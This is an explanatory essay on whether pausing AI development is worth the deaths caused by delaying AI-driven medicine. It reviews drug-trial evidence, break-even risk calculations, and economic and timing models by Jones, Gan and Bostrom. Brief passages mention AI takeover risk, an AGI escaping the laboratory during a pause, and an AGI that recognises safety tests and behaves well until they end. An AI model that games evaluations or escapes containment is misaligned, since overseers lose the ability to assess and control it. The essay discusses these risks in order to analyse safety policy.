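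The cancer forecast goes further than the trend he cites for it. Cancer death rates have fallen by about 2% a year for several decades. Another 50 years at that pace would reduce them by 64%, and another 100 years by 87%. A 95% reduction would take almost 150 years, so AI would have to do more than speed up the existing trend tenfold. Medicine also improves without superintelligence, and over a ten-year pause the same trend would lower cancer death rates by about 18%.

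### From discovery to patients

After laboratory work, new drugs have to pass three phases of human trials. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* lists the US Food and Drug Administration's typical durations: several months for the first phase, up to two years for the second and one to four years for the third. About 70% of drugs pass phase 1, 33% pass phase 2, and 25 to 30% pass phase 3, so about 6 or 7 in every 100 that enter trials pass all three. The review *Precision oncology in the age of AI* says that developing a drug often takes more than a decade and costs over $1 billion.

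Amodei thinks trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months, and researchers need a huge study to detect such a small benefit and weigh it against the side effects. A drug that works very well needs fewer trial patients and can be approved faster. Regulators approved the Covid mRNA vaccines in nine months, and he thinks highly effective drugs could normally take about a year from start to finish.

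The vaccines could be tested unusually fast, though. During a pandemic, many trial participants catch the disease within months, so researchers quickly learn whether a vaccine prevents it. A treatment for a disease that progresses slowly takes longer to test, however good it is.

Bostrom doubts that the systems just before superintelligence will reduce death rates quickly, because trials and roll-out are slow. He doesn't expect their uses outside medicine to make much immediate difference either, since most deaths today come from ageing and other medical problems.

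Some treatments never reach the people who need them. The infant mortality rate published by INED implies that about 3.5 million babies die each year before their first birthday, more than 5% of all deaths. Most would have survived in a rich country, with medicine that already exists, so better-funded clinics would help such babies much more than faster research would. Amodei says that drugs generally do get used once companies have developed them, but he concedes that eliminating infectious disease worldwide depends on poverty and inequality as well as on science.

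### How AI-designed drugs have done so far

No drug that AI discovered or designed had full FDA approval when AIAIAI.FYI last checked, in November 2026. The closest was zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis. Its developer, Takeda, expects the FDA's decision in the first quarter of 2027.

Zasocitinib works against psoriasis. In two large trials, 61% and 52% of patients taking it had at least a 90% improvement after 16 weeks, compared with 5% and 4% on a placebo, according to Fierce Biotech's *Takeda clears path to FDA with phase 3 data* (2026). Takeda also reports, in BioSpace's *Takeda’s AI-designed pill bests BMS’ Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial*, that more than 2.5 times as many patients ended up with completely clear skin on zasocitinib as on Sotyktu, an approved pill.

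Zasocitinib is a poor guide to how many lives AI will save. It is meant to treat psoriasis, which rarely kills anyone. Nimbus, which discovered it, combined machine learning with physics-based simulation to find a molecule for a target biologists already knew about, and the company's head of research rejects the label "first AI-approved drug". Nimbus identified the compound in 2020, so even this success will have taken about seven years to reach an FDA decision.

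Rentosertib is a better test. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a deadly scarring of the lungs, and its developer, Insilico Medicine, used AI both to find the protein it targets and to design the molecule. The review *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop* says that Insilico went from target to drug candidate in about 18 months, a step that usually takes the industry three to five years. Another review, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development*, warns that this figure comes from the industry.

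Xu, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested the drug in *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*. They gave 71 patients one of three dosing schedules or a placebo for 12 weeks and measured how much air the patients could breathe out after a full breath. That volume rose by an average of 98 millilitres in patients on the highest dose and fell by an average of 20 in those on the placebo.

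The result is encouraging but imprecise, because only 18 people took the highest dose. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* gives a 95% confidence interval of 11 to 186 millilitres for that group, and *TechBio 3.0* reports that the smallest improvement that matters to a patient is about 80 millilitres. The true effect could be too small to matter to patients. The data on quality of life were "largely inconclusive".

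A phase 3 trial with about 320 patients began in China in September 2026. AIAIAI.FYI reports that the main results should come in October 2029, and that a lead investigator expects approval three to four years after the trial's start if all goes well. If Insilico's figures are right, AI saved 1.5 to 3.5 years at the beginning of the process. That would shorten a ten-year process by about a third at most, far less than the tenfold speed-up Amodei predicts.

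Across the industry, AI has helped most with the earliest trials. *Clinical Potential of AI in Drug Discovery and Development* reports that 21 of the 24 AI-discovered molecules that had finished phase 1 by December 2023 succeeded. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024) reports the same success rate, 80 to 90%, and interprets it as a sign that AI is good at designing molecules with the basic properties of a drug. Only about 40% of AI-discovered molecules succeeded in phase 2, which tests whether a drug seems to work. IntuitionLabs, a vendor of AI services, describes this as close to the historical average.

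If AI raised the phase 1 pass rate from 70% to about 87% and changed nothing else, a quarter more drugs would get through all three phases. That would be useful, but it wouldn't transform medicine. AI-designed drugs have also had setbacks. IntuitionLabs says that the first to enter human trials, in January 2020, was abandoned two years later, and that the software company Schrödinger stopped work on another in 2025 after it killed two patients.

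The record so far shows that designing drugs faster leaves most of the wait for them in place. This doesn't refute Amodei's forecast, because drugs in late trials in 2026 come from the much weaker AI of several years earlier, and his 5 to 10 years begin only once far more capable systems exist.

### Car crashes

Preventing car crashes, Andreessen's example, doesn't require clinical trials, but road crashes cause only about 2% of all deaths, roughly 1.2 million a year. Self-driving cars could prevent no more than that, even if they replaced every human driver and never killed anyone.

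Proving that self-driving cars prevent deaths is also slow. Fatal crashes are rare per mile driven, so a fleet has to drive a very long way before there is enough data to judge its effect on deaths, as opposed to minor collisions. Replacing the world's cars would take even longer.

### What a pause would leave running

AlphaFold and the tools behind zasocitinib and rentosertib are specialised. Most pause proposals would let scientists keep using and improving such tools, so research would move somewhat faster than it does now. In the low column of the table, the pause therefore delays treatments by three months instead of six. A law that stopped developers from adapting large existing models to biology would allow less of this progress.

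An accelerationist can answer that developing the most important treatments requires general AI systems. Amodei, who isn't an accelerationist, supplies much of the argument. He calls AlphaFold a narrow tool in a narrow domain and says people most often misunderstand his forecast by picturing AI as a way to analyse data. He means a "virtual biologist" that chooses which problems to work on, designs the experiments, directs people or robots to run them and invents new methods. A specialised model can propose a molecule that blocks a given protein, but someone still has to work out which proteins to block.

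This matters especially for ageing, which involves many processes throughout the body. Curing one disease at a time does less for old people than the number of deaths prevented suggests. Someone cured of cancer at 85 may die of heart disease at 88, yet the cure counts as one death prevented, the same as curing a child who lives another 80 years. To gain decades for most people, medicine would have to slow or reverse ageing itself.

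Nobody knows whether that requires a general system. Amodei notes that existing drugs increase the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50%, which suggests that ordinary research can make progress on ageing. He thinks the most important missing piece may be a reliable biomarker of ageing, a measure of how fast a person's body is ageing that would let researchers see whether a drug works without waiting decades. Specialised AI might help find one.

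A powerful drug against ageing might not need decades of testing. Suppose 1,000 people in their eighties take it, another 1,000 take a placebo, and 5% of the placebo group die within a year. If the drug halves the death rate, about 25 people die in the drug group and 50 in the placebo group, a gap that chance alone would produce less than 1% of the time. Such a trial would show that the drug reduces deaths among people in their eighties over one year, but not that they will live to 150 or that a healthy 30-year-old can safely take it for 50 years.

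Bostrom acknowledges that the case for rushing to superintelligence would weaken if specialised AI produced good treatments for ageing. He imagines that people become confident that the rate of age-related decline will drop by 90% within five years without AGI. Waiting 50 years would then carry about the same risk of death as waiting nine and a half years does now (five years at the present rate plus 45 at a tenth of it). Most people could expect to survive the wait, and might sensibly prefer to spend it making AI safer. He considers such a breakthrough more plausible if AGI is still several decades away.

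### Paying for longevity research directly

In 2025, one participant suggested to Habryka that the AI industry's research money be moved into longevity, as another way to speed up medicine during a pause. Amodei's account of biology partly supports Habryka's doubt that money can buy medical progress on demand. Many major discoveries came from small projects that few people thought promising, and the large, well-funded efforts produced fewer than one might expect from their budgets.

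But the money could do a lot of good even if most of it were wasted. Adding $200 billion a year to the present budget of less than $10 billion would multiply spending on longevity at least 21-fold. Suppose, for illustration, that research speeds up only with the square root of spending, so that four times the money doubles the pace. Research on ageing would then go about 4.6 times as fast as today. That is less than half the tenfold speed-up Amodei forecasts, which fits Habryka's guess that AGI would do more for longevity. Yet if all medical research sped up 4.6-fold during the pause, the delay in the table's high column would fall from 11 months to six and a half, and the deaths from 51 million to 31 million.

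New laboratories take years to build and new biologists take years to train, so a six-month pause would end before money spent on them made much difference. A pause of ten years or more would give the spending time to have an effect, if governments or investors committed the money near the start.

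## How much AI risk must a year of delay remove to be worth its cost?

On the simplest calculation, a year of delay must lower the risk of AI catastrophe by about 0.76 percentage points to break even. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, while an AI catastrophe that killed everyone would kill 8.2 billion. The break-even rate is 62 million divided by 8.2 billion, which is the share of the world's population that dies each year.

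The calculation assumes that a successful launch would immediately end all ordinary deaths, that every life counts equally regardless of age, and that future people don't count. It also attributes a year's deaths to the pause even if AI would have killed the same people at launch. If those deaths count only when the launch would have succeeded, a year's delay has to remove less risk, and the amount falls as the risk of launching now rises: about 0.69 percentage points at a 10% risk, 0.38 at 50%, and 0.08 at 90%.

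Changing the other assumptions moves the rate much further.

| Assumption | Break-even rate (points per year) |
|---|---|
| A launch ends all ordinary deaths at once | 0.76 |
| It also prevents every non-AI catastrophe, at Ord's rate of 9% per century | 0.85 |
| The pause causes 65% of a year's deaths | 0.49 |
| AI medicine adds ten years to each life, and years count instead of lives | 0.15 |
| The pause causes 2% of a year's deaths | 0.015 |

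The 65% and 2% are the high and low results of the earlier illustration of how much a pause delays medicine. The 0.15 figure reflects that most people who die in a given year are old. If AI medicine would have given them ten more years, they each lose ten years from the delay, while the average person would lose about fifty from extinction (Bostrom's 40 plus the extra ten). A treatment that stopped ageing would remove most of this difference, because both old and young people could gain centuries. Natural hazards account for only 0.0001 points of the 0.85.

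People who debated Barnett's post on the standard case for delaying AI proposed rates from 0.002 to 1 percentage point per year. One of Barnett's opponents would accept 0.1 points of extra existential risk to get AI a year sooner, mainly because waiting exposes humanity to nuclear war, pandemics and other shocks. If ordinary deaths were the only harm from waiting, this opponent would accept just 0.002 points, nearly 400 times lower than 0.76, because the opponent cares mostly about the long-run future. Another participant doubted that any government would knowingly accept even a 0.1% risk of extinction to speed up AGI by a year, and guessed that society's rate was closer to 0.01%.

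Barnett thought the common-sense rate was closer to 1%, since people spend far more on healthcare than on preventing extinction. The opponent answered that people spend even less on curing ageing. Barnett replied that many ordinary medical treatments, and even campaigns against smoking, in effect slow ageing, and the opponent mostly agreed. But spending is weak evidence of how much people care, because healthcare mainly helps the person who gets it, while nobody can buy protection from extinction for themselves alone. People might therefore spend little on preventing extinction even if they cared a great deal about it.

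### The "1% a year" debate

Under a rounded version of the rule, developers should slow down only if each year of delay lowers the risk of extinction by more than one percentage point. LessWrong users argued about this version in 2025 in the comments on Nate Soares's *A case for courage when speaking of AI danger*, a post urging people who fear superintelligence to say so without embarrassment.

Habryka objected that anyone who consistently followed this rule would probably cause humanity's extinction within a hundred years, because they would accept at least a 1% risk every year in exchange for faster AI. His arithmetic is right, since a 1% annual risk compounds to 63% over a hundred years, and even 0.76% a year compounds to 53%.

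One reply was that humanity makes this trade only once, because apart from AI there are few ways to gamble with humanity's future for the sake of longer lives. This is a good answer if the risk of launching now is moderate. If it is 10%, someone who follows the rule and launches immediately takes a 10% risk, not a 63% risk.

The objection is stronger if the risk starts high and falls slowly. Suppose the risk is 60% now and would fall by 0.9 points a year for fifty years, to 15%. Under the rule, developers should launch at once, because no single year removes a full point. The participant who made the reply saw this possibility. They asked whether Habryka thought it would take more than thirty years to get the risk below about 50%, and added that even people who are very worried about AI don't generally believe this.

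Even in that example, the rule isn't obviously wrong for someone who counts only people alive today. On the UN's projections, about 53% of them will die in the next fifty years. If developers launch now, 40% of people survive. If they wait fifty years, 47% are still alive at the launch and 85% of those survive it, which is also about 40%, so waiting is clearly better only for someone who also cares about people born later.

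Another reply was that the 1% rule already justifies much more caution than the world is likely to show. Its writer guessed that society had about a 7% chance of spending or delaying anywhere near as much as the rule would support. The writer thought the rule would probably justify waiting about ten years and relying on closely controlled AI in the meantime, though the delay would have to remove more than ten percentage points of risk. But the writer conceded that the rule wouldn't support the much longer pauses that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Soares leads, often discusses.

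Neither side pointed out that both versions of the rule, if applied one year at a time, may lead developers to stop waiting too early. Researchers might learn little in the first three years of a pause and a great deal in the fourth, once they have better tools. It is safer to judge the delay as a whole. A ten-year pause has to remove about 8 points of risk in total, no matter when the progress comes.

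### How much safety does a year buy?

Nobody knows how much a delay would lower existential risk from AI, and published guesses range from almost nothing to 35 percentage points. Barnett doubts that even a long and well-timed delay would lower it by more than a tiny amount, though he admitted that he hadn't said much to justify this view. If he is right, hardly any pause is worth the lives lost to it.

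In the calculation for 2100, the PauseAI supporter assumed a gain of only 0.3 points a year. That is well below the break-even rate, so waiting comes out ahead only because the supporter counted future people.

Barnett's opponent expects much more from a shorter pause, guessing that a well-timed pause or slowdown of five years or less would halve the risk because people would do far more safety work in total. Over five years, that would remove an average of 5 percentage points a year from a 50% risk, or 1 point a year from a 10% risk. On this guess, a five-year pause would save more lives than it loses, in expectation, if the starting risk is above about 7.5%. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which argues for a longer halt, says that about five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough.

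The largest figure comes from *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress. In its example, going at full speed from AI that fully automates coding to AI that beats top experts at nearly all mental work takes a year and a half and carries a 75% risk of an irreversible AI takeover. If independent assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it, the takeover risk would fall to about 40% while the United States stayed ahead of China. The group offers these numbers only as an illustration and says it is highly uncertain about how fast AI will progress and how hard alignment will be.

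Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, builds an economic model around this example. Gan assumes that the fall from 75% to 40% takes a 12-month pause, and calculates that each month of safety research must then remove 8.3% of all the danger still to come. The value of one more month of pause is

*mA* − *w*,

where *m* is the protection a month of research adds, *A* is the total danger still ahead, and *w* is the danger of running the current model for another month. At the start of the 18 months, *m* is 0.086, *A* is 1.386 and *w* is 0.002. (*A* is a sum of monthly hazards, so it can be above 1, and 1.386 corresponds to a 75% chance of catastrophe.) The first month of pause then lowers the chance of catastrophe by about 3 percentage points, when it needs to lower it by only 0.06 to break even.

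Gan chose *m* to match the AI Futures Project's example, so this isn't independent evidence that pausing works. Gan says nobody has measured how much danger safety research removes. But the formula shows how unproductive the research would have to be for a pause to fail. With a 75% risk at full speed, safety research could be about 24 times less productive than in Gan's scenario and a year's pause at the start would still remove 0.76 points. With a 10% risk, it could be about ten times less productive. To show that a year at that stage isn't worth the lives lost, Barnett would have to argue that safety research is even less productive than this, or that the pause has harmful side effects.

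| Source | Assumed fall in AI risk | Points per year |
|---|---|---|
| Barnett | Tiny, even with a long delay | Close to 0 |
| PauseAI supporter | 50% to 30% in 66 years | 0.3 |
| Barnett's opponent | Half in five years, from a 10% risk | 1 |
| Barnett's opponent | Half in five years, from a 50% risk | 5 |
| AI Futures Project, with Gan's 12-month pause | 75% to 40% in one year | 35 |

### How a pause could make AI more dangerous

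Bostrom warns that a poorly implemented pause could do more harm than good. For example, computing power could build up while developers wait. Gan assumes that it doubles every six months, so a lab would restart with four times as much after one year and about 1,000 times as much after five. In Gan's scenario, research speed rises with the square root of computing power, so a lab that went straight back to full effort would develop AI at twice its earlier speed after a one-year pause and 32 times its earlier speed after a five-year one. That would leave far less time to notice problems.

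The lab could instead resume at its old pace. After a year's pause, this would take only an eighth of its computing power, down from half, and the lab could use the difference for safety. In Gan's scenario, a year's pause at the start that shifts research computing to safety leaves a 15% risk if the lab then keeps to the old pace. A similar pause that begins six weeks later and ends with a return to full effort leaves a 20% risk. A pause that also stopped the production of advanced chips, like the hardwired pause proposed in Mint, would prevent most of the build-up.

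A pause could also shift development to less careful developers. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) quotes the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, as saying that a moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". In an invented example, a pause lowers the risk of catastrophe from a careful lab's launch from 30% to 20%, but a rival's launch would carry a 50% risk. The pause then makes a catastrophe more likely if it raises the chance of the rival launching first by more than about 33 percentage points.

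The AI Futures Project replies that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, because they would have weaker American models to copy and worse algorithms to steal. It estimates that if American development halted, China would need about a year to catch up. On that estimate, a one-year pause in the United States alone would use up the whole American lead, and a ten-year pause would need China's agreement.

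A year of delay may not be long enough. In Gan's scenario, safety research has to make the final model 57 times less dangerous to keep its monthly risk under a cap close to the one the AI Futures Project suggests. That takes at least 17 months, even if the lab devotes all its computing power to safety. The lab has at most 30 months, with 18 for development at full speed and 12 before the rival catches up. If safety research were only half as productive as Gan assumes, it would take at least 34 months, and the lab could not keep the risk under the cap without losing its lead.

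A pause can also come too early or too late. Early on, researchers have only weak systems to study, which was Amodei's objection to the 2023 letter. When Gan assumes that half of what they learn from early models no longer applies to the final ones, a year's pause at the start lowers the risk by 44 points instead of 60. During a late pause, people have to live with a dangerous model while they wait, and little future danger remains for new knowledge to prevent. In roughly the last two months of Gan's 18-month period, pausing with the usual level of safety research raises the total risk.

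The AI Futures Project thinks time late in the process is worth more, because smarter AI systems can help with alignment and with governing the transition. Gan finds this when the final models make safety research three times as productive as the first ones do and half of the early knowledge is lost. The best time to begin a year's pause is then about nine months in, which leaves a 27% risk, compared with 30% for pausing at the start. If only one of these conditions holds, pausing at or near the start is best. Even in the favourable case the difference is just 3 percentage points, so the date matters less than whether researchers use the time well, as long as the pause doesn't come in the final weeks.

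A long pause also depends on governments staying careful. Barnett's opponent imagined a United States already taking strong action on AI and put the chance of some outside shock at around 1% a year. After such a shock, he saw a substantial chance that developers would build powerful AI under worse governance than before. This is a reason not to pause for longer than the safety work requires, even for someone who isn't counting ordinary deaths.

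### Jones's model

The break-even rate leaves out the income that people lose by waiting. The economist Charles Jones weighs both money and lives against the risk of extinction in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024). In his first model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction for each year it runs. (He says the 1% is made up.) Society has to decide how long to run the AI.

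The answer depends on what a year of life is worth. Jones puts it at about $250,000 in the United States, or six times the average person's yearly consumption of $40,000. Running the AI is worthwhile as long as this multiple is below the growth rate divided by the extinction risk, here 10%/1%, or ten. As people get richer, a year of life becomes more valuable to them and extra money less so, until the multiple reaches ten and they should switch the AI off.

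How soon this happens depends on how quickly extra money loses its value, which economists measure with a number called *γ*. At *γ* = 1, every doubling of income adds the same amount of wellbeing. A year of life is then worth 6 + ln *c*, where *c* is consumption as a multiple of today's. This reaches ten when consumption is 55 times today's, which takes 40 years and means a 33% risk of extinction. At *γ* = 2, wellbeing has an upper limit and a year of life is worth 7*c* − 1. This reaches ten after consumption rises by only 57%, which takes four and a half years and means a 4% risk. At *γ* = 3, the acceptable risk is 2%. If the AI's risk doubles to 2% each year, the ratio falls to five. A year of life is already worth more than that, so society should never switch the AI on.

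Jones's second model is closer to the single launch in most arguments about superintelligence. In this model, society takes a one-time risk and, if it survives, grows faster forever. He calculates the highest risk at which launching is better than never launching, with and without a fall in the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year.

| Value of extra money | 10% growth | 10% growth, deaths halved | Infinite income | Infinite income, deaths halved |
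|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls slowly (*γ* ≈ 1) | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| Falls fast (*γ* = 2) | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| Falls faster (*γ* = 3) | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

When the value of extra money falls quickly as people get richer, even infinite wealth justifies little risk, but longer life can justify much more. Jones discounts the future at 1% a year on top of the 1% death rate, so each future year counts for 2% less than the one before. Halving the death rate reduces this to 1.5%, which makes the future worth a third more, so a planner would accept up to a 25% chance of losing everything in exchange. In slides from a later talk, Jones (2025) explains more simply that people care only about their total risk of dying, whether from cancer or from AI.

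This supports Bostrom and Barnett's view that medicine is the main reason to hurry. But Jones's cutoffs compare launching with never launching, so they can't show that launching now is better than launching next year. He acknowledges that it may be best to wait until nobody can lower the risk further and only then apply the cutoffs. With a cutoff of 29%, launching at 20% risk is better than never launching, but if another year of research would bring the risk down to 18%, waiting is better still. Jones also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. He notes that many people disagree, and that their view would lower the cutoffs.

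Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, adds pauses to Jones's first model. A six-month pause that lowered the yearly risk from 1% to 0.9% or 0.95% made people better off only if extra money kept much of its value as they got richer. Even then, the pause had to lower the risk to 0.9%, or society had to give considerable weight to the future. The extension counts income but not the medical benefits of AI, which would weaken the case for waiting. Houlden also looked for the best length of pause, and at first found that it was often zero. In August 2025 he reported that his code had missed better answers, and that pausing was best in more cases once he corrected it.

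Later economic work is more cautious about launching. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, find that a planner with a realistic dislike of risk may refuse to develop AI that can do all human work if some risk of extinction remains. They say this conclusion changes only if wellbeing can rise without limit as people get richer. Jones's results suggest a large enough fall in death rates could also change it.

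Spending on safety might remove some of the same risk as a pause. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) uses the value Americans place on their lives to calculate that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, which is more than annual GDP per person. In most of the cases he considers, this justifies spending at least 1% of GDP every year on reducing AI risk, even if future generations are given no weight. The justified share could reach 5% if the risk is spread over twenty years and the spending is highly effective. Such spending wouldn't delay any medical treatment, and any risk it removed would leave less for a pause to remove.

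## What does Bostrom's 2026 model say about how long to wait?

People can use the break-even rate to judge whether one more year of delay is worthwhile. In a paper he circulated in February 2026, Bostrom looks for the best launch date, counting only the life expectancy of people alive today. If a launch now would carry a 50% risk of killing everyone, and safety research lowers that risk by 10% a year, his basic model gives a wait of about nine years. A similar formula gives about 40 years if the aim is to maximise humanity's chance of survival.

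### Launch now or never

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to heart surgery on a patient who is in danger with or without the operation. Some writers instead compare it to Russian roulette, where anyone who declines to play is safe. In the surgery comparison, the right time to operate depends on how likely the patient is to die while waiting, whether a more skilful surgeon may become available, how good life would be afterwards, and how the patient feels about risk. Bostrom's models add these considerations one at a time.

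In the first model, the only choices are to launch immediately or never. Without superintelligence, people have an average of 40 years left, and after a successful launch they have 1,400. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone, people can expect (1 − *x*) × 1,400 more years. That is more than 40 whenever *x* is below 97%.

The limit falls to 33% if superintelligence adds only 20 years to people's lives, since (1 − *x*) × 60 must then be more than 40. The 97% limit therefore depends on a cure for ageing. Without one, a better quality of life could still raise the limit, to 67% for a 20-year gain if life after the launch were twice as good.

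Like Jones's cutoffs, this test compares launching only with never launching. At a 90% risk, launching gives people 140 years of life on average, more than three times what they have without superintelligence. But launching a few years later might be far safer.

### The stopping rule

In the second model, people can wait while safety research makes the launch less dangerous. The yearly death rate is *m*₀ before the launch and *m*₁ after a successful one, and *p* is the AI risk at a given moment. This risk falls at a rate *k*. If *k* is 0.1, it drops by roughly a tenth of its current level each year.

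Bostrom sets *m*₀ at 1/40 and *m*₁ at 1/1,400. With a risk of 50% and a *k* of 0.1, waiting another year is clearly better, because it lowers the risk by about 5 percentage points. A successful launch gives each person 1,400 more years of life, so the lower risk gains them 70 years on average, plus the year they spend waiting. But each person also has a 2.5% chance of dying during that year and missing a 50% chance of 1,400 more years, an average loss of 17.5 years.

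The gain shrinks as the risk falls, because a tenth of a small risk is less than a tenth of a large one. The loss grows, because people who die while waiting miss a launch that has become more likely to succeed. The best time to launch is when the two are equal:

1 + *kp*/*m*₁ = *m*₀(1 − *p*)/*m*₁.

Solving for *p* gives the stopping rule, which is to wait until the risk has fallen to

*p* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *k*).

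With these numbers the threshold is 0.0243/0.125, or 19.4%. A risk that starts at 50% takes ln(0.5/0.194)/0.1, or about 9.5 years, to fall that far. If the risk is already below the threshold, people should launch at once.

The rule matches the formula in Appendix A of the paper, where a yearly percentage *g* is converted into a continuous rate, −ln(1 − *g*). A fall of exactly 10% a year is a continuous rate of 0.105, so the wait is slightly shorter, at 9.4 years. The table uses the appendix's formula to calculate the wait for other starting risks and rates of progress.

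| Risk of launching now | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No wait | No wait | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | No wait | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | No wait | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |
| 95% | 31 years | 15 years | 4.8 years | 2.0 years |

In Bostrom's model, long waits are best only when the risk that the launch kills everyone starts very high and falls fairly slowly. If safety research moves very fast, the launch is soon safe enough. Very slow progress also favors launching early, because most people would die before waiting had helped much. With a starting risk of 50%, the best wait is nine years if the risk falls by 10% a year, but it is best to launch immediately if the risk falls by only 1% a year.

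If successful superintelligence made people immortal, instead of letting them live 1,400 years, the threshold in the example with 10% progress would rise only from 18.6% to 19.2%, and the wait would still be about nine years. This is because a longer life makes it more important both to reach the launch alive and for the launch to succeed. One reader on LessWrong objected that 1,400 years was arbitrary, and claimed that a million or a billion would have favoured an immediate launch in all but extreme cases, but the formula doesn't support that claim. The length of life matters much more if the gain is small. With only 20 extra years, the threshold is about 7% and the wait is 20 years.

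The model also assumes that waiting changes only the date and the risk. Gan calls a similar assumption the "repeated-path benchmark", in which a lab resumes after a pause and follows exactly the path it would have followed anyway, at the same pace. The build-up of computing power described earlier would violate this assumption.

### Discounting, better lives and caution

The calculations so far count a year of life the same whenever it comes. Many people care less about the distant future, and Bostrom represents this with a discount of 3% a year. After discounting, 1,400 years of life are worth only 1.8 times as much as 40 years, instead of 35 times. People then have less reason to accept the risk of an early launch, so the best launch date is later. If safety research made no progress, launching would be worthwhile only at a risk below 44%, compared with 97% without discounting.

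He next supposes that each year after the launch is twice as good as a year now. This makes waiting less attractive, but the effect has a limit. With 10% progress and a starting risk of 50%, people should wait about three and a half years even if life afterwards would be infinitely good, because the wait still makes them more likely to reach it.

Finally, the model accounts for people's caution about risking their lives. Few people would take a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately, so a second 40 years must be worth less to them than the first. Using estimates from health economics, Bostrom assumes that doubling a person's expected years, after the adjustments for time and quality, makes their life about 67% more valuable instead of 100%.

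The next table shows the wait if the risk falls by 10% a year. Each row keeps the changes made in the rows above it.

| Model | 20% risk now | 50% risk now | 80% risk now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Future discounted at 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Life after launch twice as good | No wait | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Extra years worth less | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

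For a 50% starting risk, the waits in the table range from about seven to eleven years, so assumptions about preferences matter less than the rate of safety progress, which can change the wait from zero to more than nine years. Even with all three adjustments, launching at 8.4 years still carries a 21% risk of killing everyone.

### Pausing once AGI exists

Bostrom then divides the wait into the time before AGI exists and a deliberate pause afterwards, because developers can't launch a superintelligence they haven't built. He expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI arrives, when researchers can study the real system instead of its weaker predecessors and can use it to help with the work. He expects very rapid progress for weeks or months, good progress for about another year, moderate progress for several years, and then a long period of very slow progress once researchers have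 solved the easier problems.

In some of his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year in the first of these periods, 25% in the second, 5% in the third and 2% from then on. Suppose the first period lasts three months, the second lasts a year, and the risk is 50% when AGI arrives. The risk is then about 37% after three months and 28% after fifteen. That is already below the 32% threshold that the stopping rule gives for a rate of 5% a year, so the pause should end after fifteen months. If the risk instead fell by 10% a year in the third period, the threshold would be about 19%, and the pause should last around five years. In this example, the best length depends heavily on how much researchers can still learn after the first year.

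A month of research is worth more after AGI exists, so it can make sense to hurry beforehand. Bostrom sums up this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". When his model also lets the decision-maker speed up the arrival of AGI, the best launch date is often earlier than it would have been without any intervention. In one case where AGI would normally take five years, the launch comes after 1.3 years.

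Most pause campaigners want developers to stop before they build AGI, whereas Bostrom would let them build it and then pause before releasing it widely. His plan is safe only if AGI can't do catastrophic harm while researchers are testing it. In the models, all the AI risk comes at launch, but if an AGI escaped from the laboratory during the pause, the launch date would be irrelevant.

The simplest way to carry out the plan would be for the leading developer to use up its lead on extra precautions. Bostrom finds this relatively attractive because it needs no new regulator and ends when a competitor catches up. But he puts the present lead at a few months and says it isn't clear who has it. That is too short for even the fifteen-month pause in the example, so rivals would have to pause too.

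Bostrom also considers a change in the death rate once AGI exists. If it fell to the level he expects after a successful launch, the best pause would be longer, though not dramatically, because researchers would already have made their fastest progress and people who discount the future at 3% a year are impatient for a better life even when their risk of dying is low. With a discount rate of 1.5%, they would wait much longer if the AI risk was still high. If the death rate doubled instead, the best pause would be somewhat shorter.

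### Testing before launch

In the models above, people know the risk, but in reality they would have to find out, so Bostrom adds safety tests. When AGI arrives, its risk could be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, and people consider all seven equally likely. Researchers test the system each time their work has cut its risk by another fifth. A system with a 30% risk has a 30% chance of failing a test.

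By the first test, the average risk has fallen from 50% to 40%. A pass should lower the estimate to about 24%, and a failure should raise it to about 64%. People can learn a good deal from one test about whether the system is terrible, but even after several passes they can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one.

People who use such tests shouldn't fix a launch date in advance, but should launch early if the system keeps passing and continue working on it if it keeps failing. In most of Bostrom's scenarios, a system that starts out fairly safe is ready within a year or two. He adds that tests help only if decision-makers are willing to act on bad results. The model also assumes that an AGI can't recognise a test and behave well until it is over. A dangerous system that could do this would be more likely to pass.

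### Who has most reason to hurry?

Many people have far more or far less than the average of 40 years left to live. With a 50% risk and a *k* of 0.1, someone with ten years left should want a launch almost immediately under the stopping rule, while someone with sixty years left should want to wait about 13 years. People who are poor or in pain also have less to lose and more to gain from a launch.

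Bostrom argues that this favours an earlier launch for prioritarians, who think a benefit matters more when it goes to someone worse off. He considers whether poor countries' younger populations affect this argument, since young people have more time to wait. He concludes that people in poor countries still have fewer years left on average, although the gap is much smaller than the gap in life expectancy at birth.

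The argument depends on what makes someone badly off. If it is having few years left, old people deserve more weight and the launch should come sooner, but if it is having lived few years so far, the young deserve more weight. On what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, a person who reaches about seventy has had a complete life and gains little from more years. The launch should then come much later, because the old would gain less from superintelligence, while the young would lose a normal life if the launch failed.

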